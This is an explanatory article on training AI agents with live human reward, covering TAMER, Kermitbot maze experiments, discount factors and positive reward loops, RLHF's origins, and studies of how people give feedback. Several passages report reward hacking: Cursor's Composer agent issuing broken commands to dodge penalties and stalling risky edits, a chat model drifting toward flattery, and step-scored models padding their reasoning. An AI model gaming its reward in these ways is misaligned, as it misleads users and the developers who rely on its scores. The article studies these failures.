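# Teaching AI agents with human reward, and how human teachers adapt their feedback

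## Teaching a machine by reward and punishment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number, positive or negative, that follows an action. Usually a programmer writes the formula that produces it, such as ten points for winning the game or minus one for hitting a wall. A person can also supply the number live, by watching the program act and pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad". Researchers call this *interactive shaping*, a term from animal training, and call the signals *human reward*. The person is the teacher (many papers say "trainer") and the program is the learner.

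Teaching a machine this way has practical advantages. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that a self-driving car should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers, and that most people cannot program. But almost anyone can tell a good move from a bad one and press a key. These key presses are hard to interpret because people react late, praise for reasons of their own, and stop when they are satisfied or bored. A learner that treats their praise like points in a game can end up doing something the teacher did not want.

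### A session with Kermitbot

In a series of experiments reported in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), paid online workers taught a simulated green robot called Kermitbot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. Every 0.8 seconds, the robot tries to move up, down, left or right, and it stays in place if a wall blocks it. The shortest route from the start to the water takes 19 moves, or about fifteen seconds, but the robot first has to learn the way.

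Pressing the forward slash key rewards the robot and makes the screen flash blue, while pressing "z" punishes it and makes the screen flash red. Each press counts as +1 or −1, but Knox and Stone did not tell the teachers these values, only that rapid presses send a stronger signal. The arrow keys do nothing, so the teacher cannot steer the robot. Because people need a moment to react, the software credits each press to whatever the robot was doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier.

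Before the session, every teacher drove the robot to the water three times by hand and then had a practice round. In the first maze experiment, the session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps (four minutes). Nobody told the teachers what to reward, so one might reward every move he would have made himself, while another might give a burst of rewards only when the robot reached the water. The instructions did promise 25% more pay to the teachers of the better half of the robots, judged by how quickly a robot could reach the water.

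In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation the learner is in, which in this maze is the cell it occupies. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go right along the corridor and up at the corner".

Now suppose the robot stands three moves from the water, and the teacher presses the reward key once for each correct move. The rewards are 1, 1 and 1. The *return* is the sum of present and future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

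return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. With γ = 1, the robot's return is 3. With γ = 0.9, it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. With γ = 0, it is 1, because only the immediate reward counts. Researchers call such a learner *myopic*.

A fork in the path illustrates two more terms, value and advantage. For now, the reward is programmed: the robot gets −1 for every move except the one that reaches the water, which gets 0, and there is no discounting. The short way takes three moves and returns −2, while the long way takes five and returns −4. If the robot picks between them at random with equal probability, its expected return is −3, which is the *value* of the fork under its current policy. The *advantage* of an action is its own return minus that value, so the short way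 has an advantage of +1 and the long way −1. Advantages change as the robot learns. Once it takes the short way nine times in ten, the value of the fork rises to −2.2 and the advantage of the short way shrinks to 0.2, although the path is no shorter than before.

### The interactive shaping problem

Knox and Stone stated the problem in its standard form in 2009. A learner receives a sequence of states and chooses an action in each. A person who understands some measure of performance on the task watches and occasionally gives the learner positive and negative numbers, which correlate with the person's opinion of what the learner has just done. The problem is how the learner can find the best policy, *as ranked by the performance measure*, from this information alone.

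The learner must maximise a performance "which it cannot measure", as Knox and Stone put it, and has only the teacher's key presses to learn from. On the University of Texas at Austin project page, *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, the researchers explain that they limit the problem to tasks with a predefined performance measure so that they can evaluate shaping algorithms. Outside the laboratory, the measure would be whatever the teacher has in mind.

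The software's designer gives the learner a *learning objective*, something it can compute from human reward, such as "earn the largest possible sum". The teacher has a *task objective*, which is what he or she wants done. A learner can do very well on the learning objective and badly on the task objective.

Knox and Stone illustrate this with a teacher who wants a robot to come to her. She gives a reward of 1 for each action that fits the goal and 0 for the rest. From three moves away, a robot that walks straight to her gets 3. If it first steps back, it gets 0 for that step and 1 for each of the four moves forward, for a total of 4. A robot that maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards should therefore step back, and it can do so repeatedly to collect more. A myopic robot considers only the immediate reward, so it walks forward. The teacher and her key presses are the same in both cases,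 and only the learning objective differs.

Knox and Stone argue that the designer should choose an objective that suits the reward people naturally give, rather than ask the teacher to punish backward steps more harshly, since some objectives may not work with human teaching even after instruction and practice. They grant that people do adapt to the learner they are teaching, and much of the later research examines how far they adapt.

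### Other things a person can give a learner

Pressing a key is one of several ways to pass knowledge to a machine. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, sort them into telling, showing and shaping. Telling means giving advice of the form "in this situation, do that". Advice carries a lot of information, but the adviser must know what went wrong, and people can often see that the learner did badly without being able to say why. Showing means taking the controls so that the learner can copy. This asks more of people than the criticism used in shaping, because some machines have too many moving parts for a simple remote control and some, like a helicopter, need an expert pilot.

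Teaching by correction falls between demonstrating a task and shaping behavior with reward. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) surveys interactive imitation learning, in which a robot first learns from recorded demonstrations and then attempts the task while a person watches. When the robot makes a mistake, the person steps in and corrects it, and the policy adjusts. Unlike a fixed set of demonstrations, the corrections come from the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead it into.

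A correction also differs from a key press because it directly affects the task. A person who grabs the controls teaches the robot and moves the object it is holding, while Kermitbot's keys move nothing in the maze. The keys are a *separate channel*, a way to give feedback without affecting the task itself, so a teacher can freely exaggerate, encourage or stay silent. When the same action both teaches the robot and performs the task, giving a clearer lesson may make the immediate result worse. Assistance games, models in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start, deal with that case.

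With pairwise comparisons, the person does not need to watch the learning live. They pick the better of two finished attempts, and the learner gets a ranking but no score for individual steps.

The word "shaping" causes confusion because much of the technical literature uses it differently, for extra reward that a designer adds to a programmed task reward to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of these and related methods, two of which are interactive human shaping and learning from preferences. In the interactive shaping problem, there is no task reward, so the learner has only human reward to learn from.

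### From Cobot to language models

An early large trial involved Cobot, a program in the Living Room, a chat room in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave the program nine actions, among them proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call, and keeping quiet. Any user could type "reward" or "punish". A hug also counted as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. Cobot kept a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of everyone in the room, so that no single enthusiastic user could control its behavior.

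Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, roughly one for every twenty actions. Most people soon lost interest, and 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. The most active teacher, "User M", gave feedback 594 times and clearly loved roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with probability 0.99.

The average reward Cobot received fell over the five months, so by the usual measure the experiment failed. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Users' tastes changed, as behavior that was novel at first became irritating, and once Cobot behaved as people wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it. The evidence for the second reason comes mainly from two users, M and one other, who gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked. Two users are little evidence,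 and the study can't be repeated on LambdaMOO as it was in 2000. Still, the experiment is a clear example of the gap between the two objectives, because the reward fell while the service improved.

Other researchers of the 2000s trained robotic and simulated dogs with the clicker method that real dog trainers use. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach an agent in a virtual kitchen, and the agent added their reward to its programmed reward. In 2009 Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a framework that instead predicts the teacher's reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. In the following years, experimenters also used human reward to train physical robots and the controller of a prosthetic limb. COACH, a later algorithm, treats feedback as a sign of advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior.

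In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), Lambert (2026) names TAMER as one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. The main link between the two is a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues. People compared short clips of a program playing Atari video games, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program then maximised the predicted reward. From 2019, researchers applied the idea to language models. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual method: teach the model to follow instructions, train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of its answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. OpenAI then used much the same methods to train ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in the final training of a language model, alongside imitation of good answers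 and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

RLHF and Kermitbot both take their reward from a person's judgement and share the risk that comes with it, but the settings are otherwise rather different. In the standard form of RLHF that Lambert describes, the learner receives a prompt, gives one complete answer and gets a single score for it. The answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Because each episode has only one reward, there are no later rewards to discount, so the choice of γ, which decides whether a robot walks to its teacher or dithers, hardly matters. The person also does not watch the model as it learns, and most questions about how teachers change their feedback *during* training require a live teacher.

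### Live feedback in 2025 and 2026

Live teachers are common in robotics, but they mostly correct the robot and seldom praise it. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or getting nowhere. Consistent with this, the logs show slower progress before takeovers than at other times. But the human's action beat the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, by a reference estimate of long-term return. Other systems also have people judge whether the robot succeeded. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the operator can take over but also labels each attempt a success or a failure, since a person can see that a plug is not fully in its socket when the robot's camera does not show it.

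All this takes a person's full attention, and much current work tries to need less of it. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "human bottleneck" of fatigue, delay and cost, and propose a method that needs no live supervisor. On five tasks with a real robot arm, the *UniIntervene* (2026) method needed 57% fewer human interventions than an earlier system, HiL-SERL, and raised average success by 8.6%.

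Software companies have the opposite problem. They get plenty of feedback, but from people who are not trying to teach. The code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company turns this into reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting data from it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

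Pressing Tab also puts the code in the file, so it is not a separate channel for feedback. In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for its coding agent, Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours. The gap between the two objectives appeared again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the engineers had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, provided the reward captures what users want. In both of these cases it did not, and the engineers had to change it.

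The closest modern counterpart to Kermitbot's two keys is the thumbs-up button in a chat window. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose developers trained a model to predict thumbs-ups, but found the prediction unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, which made the model favour long replies over questions. They also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, while saying thank you and good night, which made it favour flattery. The developers now use the prediction only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies.

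## Is human praise a total to maximise or a verdict on one action?

The developers of that chat system could give the thumbs-up less weight because they had other signals to train on. Kermitbot learns only from its teacher's key presses, so its designer must decide how the software should treat them. It can add up the praise and steer the robot towards the largest total over time. Or it can treat each press as a verdict on what the robot has just done, and choose the action likely to get the best verdict now. TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework, takes the second approach.

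### How TAMER works

The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". In the original version by Knox and Stone, the learner keeps a model of the teacher's reward and runs through the same loop at every time step:

1. Add up the key presses since the last step.
2. If there were any, compare their sum with the reward the model predicted, and adjust the model to reduce the error.
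3. Observe the new state and predict the reward for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction, then wait for the next step.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.2 for moving right in a certain cell, and the teacher presses the reward key once after that move, giving a reward of 1. The error is 0.8. If the learner corrects a fifth of the error each time, the prediction rises to 0.36, and further presses push it towards 1. This is supervised learning, which means fitting a model to labelled examples. The teacher's press in TAMER is a label on recent behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the learner has to work out which action that was.

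Unlike many reinforcement learners, this learner seldom needs to try random actions. If it does something bad, the teacher punishes it until the predicted human reward for that action falls below that for some other action, which the learner then tries. This fails when the teacher doesn't know about the best action.

People press the feedback button slightly after the action they are judging, so the software has to estimate which action they meant. This is easy in Tetris, where one action is the whole placement of a falling piece and there is less than one placement per second. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one. The learner there acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a press comes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the event it refers to, with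 every delay in that range equally likely. Each action then gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the teacher meant it.

For example, suppose the teacher presses the key just as an action ends. That action began 0.15 seconds before the press and gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The previous action ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press. Only 0.10 seconds of it falls inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two actions before that fall wholly inside the window and get 37.5% each. The shares add up to 100%, so a press is never counted more than once.

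### Two assumptions about teachers

Knox, Glass and colleagues base this design on two assumptions in *How humans teach agents*. The first is that a teacher who judges an action has already considered its long-run effects, just as a chess coach who frowns at a move is thinking about the position it leads to. The second is that feedback is delayed only by the time it takes to form a judgement and press a key. If both hold, a key press is roughly a noisy estimate of the return the teacher expects to follow from the action. Adding up these estimates would be a mistake because each already includes future benefits, so the sum would count the same benefits again at every step.

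The early results suggest that the assumptions hold well enough in simple games. In Knox and Stone's Tetris study, nine people trained agents that cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. A conventional reinforcement learner needed hundreds of games to reach about 30. But the best conventional methods eventually did much better, clearing up to 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the human teachers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the play any more. In Mountain Car, with 19 teachers, the TAMER learners did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts and about as well after that. TAMER learned quickly, but the teachers' own knowledge seems to have limited how well it could perform.

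*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network so that the learner could work from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The network first learned, without a teacher, to compress two successive images from 51,200 numbers to 100. During training the software stored every key press and learned from it repeatedly, since people press keys far less often than a network can update. Nine people each trained a player for 15 minutes. Six of the players beat their teachers' own scores, and the other three matched them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time.

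Bowling also strained the assumption of a small delay, because the teachers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to everything that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds before a press, which at 20 frames per second is about 76 frames. This worked better than a narrower window that favoured the last second. But a teacher who waits for the pins is reporting the result rather than predicting it, and the method works because in bowling the result comes quickly. In a task where a mistake shows up ten minutes later, a teacher would have to judge the action before seeing its effect, or press the key too late for the software to connect the press to the action.

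### What happens when the learner adds praise up

TAMER is myopic, with a discount factor of 0. Most other early systems looked ahead, but not far. Knox and Stone collected their discount factors and found 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for the virtual kitchen and 0.9 for some others, while learners with programmed rewards rarely use less than 0.9. The controller of the prosthetic limb used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value. For Kermitbot, which moves every 0.8 seconds, a reward nineteen moves away keeps 83% of its value at a factor of 0.99.

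Nobody had explained why researchers kept choosing low values. Researchers also still face this choice. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) credits an earlier system, GUIDE, with better results on difficult visual tasks from using people's live ratings directly as a reward signal. The robot from the first section shows what can go wrong. It stands three steps from its goal, and the teacher gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. The *episode*, or single attempt at the task, ends at the goal, and no reward follows.

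With discount factor γ, going straight to the goal earns

1 + γ + γ²

The robot can also pace back and forth, one step forward and one step back, forever. It then earns +1 on every other step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.5, going straight earns 1.75 and pacing earns 1.33, so the robot goes to the goal. With γ = 0.9, going straight earns 2.71 and pacing earns 5.26, so the robot paces. The teacher has not rewarded a step in the wrong direction in either case.

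Where is the threshold? Setting the two formulas equal gives about 0.755, but this compares only two plans, and the robot has a better one. It can walk to the last square before the goal, collecting +1 for each step, and start pacing there. On that square, finishing earns 1. Stepping back earns 0, then +1 for coming forward again, and so on, for a total of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). The robot is indifferent when

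γ/(1 − γ²) = 1, or γ² + γ − 1 = 0

The positive solution is γ = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Above that value the robot never enters the goal.

| Discount factor | Straight to the goal | Pacing from the start | Pacing at the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **1.75** | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.96 | **2.37** |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.26 | **5.74** |

At 0.7 the robot's behavior would puzzle a teacher, because it heads directly for the goal, as she taught it, but turns back one step before reaching it.

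Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*, meaning a series of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in human reward. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, a learner can repeat a positive circuit forever for an infinite return, which no reward at the goal can exceed. A lower discount factor makes the return finite but still large. If a circuit gives an average reward of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, the return is about 50, and the teacher would need about fifty presses at the goal to exceed it. Positive circuits are also easy to create by accident because teachers usually praise more than they punish, as 45 of 46 did in two earlier experiments.

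The teacher could remove the circuit in the example by punishing each backward step as strongly as she rewards a forward one, but in a real maze she would have to do this for every loop the robot could walk.

The designer might instead subtract 1 from every reward, so that a step forward counts as 0 and a step back as −1. The two actions keep their order, but going straight now earns 0 and every detour earns less, so the robot goes to the goal at any discount factor, including 0. The drawback is that a learner whose rewards are all negative has a reason to end the episode in any way it can. A robot that can reach the water or fall into a pit will choose the pit if the pit is closer, even if the teacher wants it to avoid pits.

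Similar loops appear in the training of language models, where another model often scores each step of the reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when training added up the scores, the model wrote more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that solved the problem. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward under two such scoring methods rose quickly while accuracy fell, because the model produced long, repetitive text. Averaging the scores does not reliably help. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many tiny steps when they were rewarded for their share of correct steps. Under another formula, they packed the whole solution into a single step, since one correct step out of one is a perfect score. These scores came from software, so they are weak evidence of how people praise, but the same arithmetic applies to human rewards.

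### Letting the task continue

In the example, the robot loses out by reaching the goal because it then gets no more praise. Suppose that, instead of ending the episode at the goal, the software puts the robot back at the start and counts rewards from the next attempt towards the same return. Researchers call this a *continuing* task, as opposed to an *episodic* one.

Going straight now earns +1 on every step without end:

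1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, that total is 10, compared with 5.26 for pacing. For any discount factor below 1, no other plan can do better, because +1 is the most the robot can earn on any step. With γ = 1, both plans earn an infinite total, so the totals can't be used to compare them.

The change also solves the more general problem that the level of praise, not just the order of the rewards, can affect which plan is best. In an episodic task, a generous teacher who adds the same amount to every reward raises the value of long plans more than that of short ones. In a continuing task, every plan lasts equally long, so adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of all plans equally and the best plan stays the best.

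### Six experiments

The arithmetic assumes an idealised teacher, so Knox and Stone ran six experiments to see what happens with real ones. They began with models of human reward from the 19 people who had earlier taught Mountain Car, and trained a standard reinforcement learner on each model for 4,000 episodes, using discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 did. As the discount factor rose, the car collected more predicted human reward but performed worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained with γ = 1, and all five were moving in loops.

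Those people had taught a myopic learner, though, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently. To test this, Knox and Stone needed a robot that maximised the total *while* the person was teaching it, and did so well enough that they could not blame a failure on poor planning. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, keeps TAMER's model of human reward but chooses actions by a method called value iteration. It gives each cell of the maze a value V, and updates it by the rule

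V(cell) = the highest, over the four moves, of [predicted reward for the move + γ × V(next cell)]

The software has the maze's layout and applies this rule to all 30 cells about 40 times during each 0.8-second move. So within a few moves of a key press, the robot has a nearly optimal plan for the new predictions. With γ = 0, the second term is zero and VI-TAMER acts as TAMER does.

In the episodic maze, 42 teachers each trained a Kermitbot with one of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The drop from 0 to 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance and the drop from 0 to 0.9 was unlikely to be, but the drop from 0 to 0.7 could well have been. With only seven to ten teachers per discount factor, the experiment was too small to locate the threshold precisely.

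The robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than all the others with the same discount factor. This result would be expected from positive circuits, but not if praise simply measured success. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit, although a preview in the same article gives 86.6%. Half of the teachers who punished more than they praised still created one.

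The teachers adapted their feedback to the robot. All those with a myopic robot gave more praise than punishment, while most of those whose robots had discount factors of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One teacher, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the reward key got little response and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." People can evidently change their feedback to suit a learner that handles praise badly, but many of these teachers did not change it enough.

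Knox and Stone then repeated the experiment with 107 teachers and a continuing task. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start as before, but the software no longer treated this as the end. Robots with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 now did about equally well, and higher praise no longer went with failure. The success rate was highest at 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times in the allotted 300 steps, compared with 12 of 23 at a factor of 1. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted learner with live human reward.

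The success depended on a maze small enough for the software to recalculate every cell constantly. In larger tasks, a learner has to concentrate on the states it can soon reach. Knox and Stone imitated this with a version of the algorithm that plans by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from the robot's current position, so that nearby cells get most of the updates. With γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, the median robot took 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

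Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again the cause. All values start at 0, and because most feedback is positive, the values of familiar cells rise while those of distant cells stay at 0. The robot therefore prefers the places it already knows and never gets near the water. The teacher cannot praise it there, so the model learns nothing about the part of the maze that matters. Starting all values high would make the robot explore, but it would ignore much of the teacher's feedback for a while and seem unable to learn.

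With this local planning, the maze experiment found no clear difference in success between the continuing and episodic versions. A further Mountain Car experiment reused the old reward models with a learner that also favoured nearby states. Making the task continuing helped at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. But performance fell steadily as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and the best result was not reliably better than a myopic learner's.

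The last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. In the episodic version without a pit, a teacher could succeed by punishing everything, because this drove the robot to the only exit. With the pit, the same strategy drove the robot into it. All 59 teachers trained robots that used a discount factor of 0.99, and VI-TAMER in the continuing task again did best.

In the episodic task, however, the robots that planned locally did better than those that planned almost perfectly. Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. A learner with the wrong objective may do less harm if it is bad at pursuing it, so a better algorithm may not fix such problems.

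### What a myopic learner gives up

Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical use because most real tasks are too large for methods like VI-TAMER. They still think the greatest gains will eventually come from learners that look ahead. A myopic robot learns what to do in each place but not why. If its teacher has praised "right, right, up" along a corridor, it can repeat those moves, but it hasn't learned that the water is the goal.

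Knox and Stone measured this in the continuing experiment by taking only the robots that had learned the route and starting them from each of ten cells off the route. Of the 19 successful robots trained with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells. Those trained with lower values of γ did so less often. This could be partly because far-sighted robots wandered through more of the maze during training.

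A second test blocked the usual route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, as did one of 14 trained with 0.9 and one of 12 trained with 1. None trained with 0 or 0.7 did. A myopic robot may turn back one cell from the obstacle, but there it still predicts the most reward for moving toward the obstacle again. A far-sighted robot has high values around the water, so when one path closes, those values make another path attractive. But more than half of the robots trained with 0.99 failed, so even they had learned the goal only in part.

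This means more work for the teacher of a myopic robot, who must show it the right move in each kind of situation and cannot expect it to find a better route than the one she has in mind. The robot also depends on her foresight. If she praises a step that looks sensible but does not lead to the goal, a later lack of reward will not teach the robot that the step was a mistake.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, describe a case of this with an AI judge instead of a human teacher. They trained a language model to edit film trailers, which can take more than 60 turns. The model received a score for the finished edit, and in some versions a second AI model also scored each turn, with each score credited only to that turn. At first the extra scores improved the model's use of the editing tools. With further training, the scores kept rising but the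 model finished fewer tasks, because it reasoned at excessive length and called tools it did not need.

The remedy was to reduce the weight of the turn scores to zero partway through training. On the longest type of task, this gave a final result of 0.293, compared with 0.239 when the weight stayed constant and 0.201 with no turn scores. Judging single steps helped early in training but hurt later, at least with a judge that could not tell which steps would matter in the end.

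The same choice between totals and verdicts arises implicitly in the training of chat models, where the standard method scores each reply on its own. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that in a conversation of many turns this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, and that the developers do not explain why. This would be odd if the scores were true rewards, which are supposed to accumulate over a conversation, but it makes sense if people comparing two replies judge how far each falls short of the best possible one, because that judgement already takes the rest of the conversation into account.

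If a designer adds up scores of this kind anyway, loops with a positive total score can reappear for a different reason. Comparisons between two clips of equal length show only which is better, so adding 1 to the score of every step would leave all the comparisons unchanged. But as with Kermitbot, it can turn a loop's total from negative to positive. Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small simulated mazes, with a program supplying the preferences. They compared learners that added up the scores with learners that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best available loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. A positive loop kept the learner that added scores from ever finishing, and a negative one made it finish even when it should have carried on. Recording a score of 0 for the time after a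 task ends reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

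## Feedback as communication rather than reinforcement

Adding up praise may cause trouble because people mean it as a judgment of the learner's actions. Mark Ho, a psychologist then at Brown University, and his colleagues tested this by having people train virtual dogs. They concluded that people use rewards and punishments to tell a learner which actions are right, rather than as something for it to collect. The experiments show fairly clearly what feedback people give, but it is harder to establish what they intend by it.

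### Two reasons to give a child candy

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two hypotheses about what parents are doing when they give their two-year-old, Alex, a hug and some candy for using the toilet for the first time. Under "evaluative feedback as reinforcement", they are creating an incentive, and they expect Alex to learn that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. Under "evaluative feedback as communication", they are telling him which behaviour is right, and they expect him to infer from the candy that using the toilet is correct.

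Both hypotheses are about the teacher, but Ho and colleagues define each by the kind of learner it suits. Reinforcement suits a *reward-maximising* learner, which picks the actions with the highest return, as Kermitbot did when it had a high discount factor. Communication suits an *action-signalling* learner, which treats feedback as evidence about the teacher's *target policy*, the set of moves the teacher considers right. This learner starts with a probability for every possible target policy and updates it by Bayes' rule:

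P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback₁ | policy) × P(feedback₂ | policy) × …

In the version Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback f runs from −1 to +1 and multiplies the odds that an action is right by e²ᶠ. Suppose a dog on a certain tile has three possible moves, each equally likely to be right. A reward of +1 for one move multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 33% to 79%. A second reward raises it to 96%. After that, more praise for the same move changes almost nothing, so this learner has no reason to repeat the move just to earn more praise.

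Both hypotheses predict the same feedback for a single choice, such as pressing a lever once. Their predictions differ when the task has several steps, because a teacher can then create a positive circuit, a loop that earns the learner a net reward.

### A child who goes on sharing

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) explain how learning from feedback as communication differs from learning from it as reinforcement. They first distinguish reward, such as the taste of honey, from value, the learned prediction of reward that makes opening the honey jar worthwhile.

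A learner that takes praise as *reward feedback* treats it as a pleasant experience and acts to get more of it. A learner that takes praise as *value feedback* treats it as information that an action leads to something good, and directly raises its estimate of that action's value.

Ho and colleagues also distinguish two things that learning can change. In a *value update*, the learner revises its predictions about which actions lead to reward, but what it finds rewarding stays the same. In a *reward update*, the learner adopts the teacher's goals, coming to find something rewarding because the teacher does.

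The main example is a father who wants his daughter to share her toys. He praises her when she shares and scolds her when she hoards them, but later he is no longer there to do either. If she shared to get his praise, sharing loses its value to her once the praise ends, and she stops. Psychologists call this *extinction*.

If she took his praise as value feedback, she thinks sharing leads to something she already wants, perhaps lasting friendships. His absence gives her no reason to change her mind, so she keeps sharing. Her belief may fade if sharing never brings her anything, but not because the praise has ended. If she instead made a reward update, she likes sharing for its own sake and may look for new ways to do it.

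A learner can also infer more from value feedback than the teacher has directly commented on. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair because he could then reach a butcher's knife on the kitchen counter. If he takes the scolding only as an unpleasant result of climbing, he learns to avoid the chair. But if he asks himself why she scolded him, he may realise that she objects to his whole plan of using the chair to get the knife from the counter. The myopic Kermitbot could not make this kind of inference.

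Children often keep up a behaviour after the rewards for it end. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been served it. In another experiment, adults used praise or scolding to teach boys aged 8 to 11 whether to donate their winnings to another child, and two weeks later the boys still did as they had been taught.

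These results count against the idea that children act only for the next sticker. But a child who eats a vegetable for a sticker may also find that it tastes better than he thought, which is ordinary learning from experience. Ho and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial because few experiments have tested these mechanisms with rewards and punishments.

### A school of 24 dogs

Ho, Littman and colleagues published their first test in 2015, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. In the main experiment, 39 online workers helped to train a "school" of 24 virtual dogs to walk to a house without trampling the garden. The yard is a grid of nine tiles, with the dog starting at the bottom left and the house at the top right. The correct route follows a path two tiles up and then two tiles right, and the other four tiles are garden.

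Each teacher watched 24 clips, one for each possible move from each tile in the yard, with a different dog in each clip. After each clip, the teacher set a slider anywhere from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between. Because every dog was new, the teacher had only that one move to judge.

Ho and colleagues then added up the rewards a dog would get for walking in a loop: up, up and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. A teacher who praises every correct move (+0.5) and scolds every wrong one (−0.5) gives this loop 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, because stepping out of the garden is also correct. The dog therefore gains reward by walking in circles, even when the teacher punishes mistakes as strongly as she rewards correct moves. The real teachers gave the loop +1.20 on average, and 36 of 39 gave it a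 positive total.

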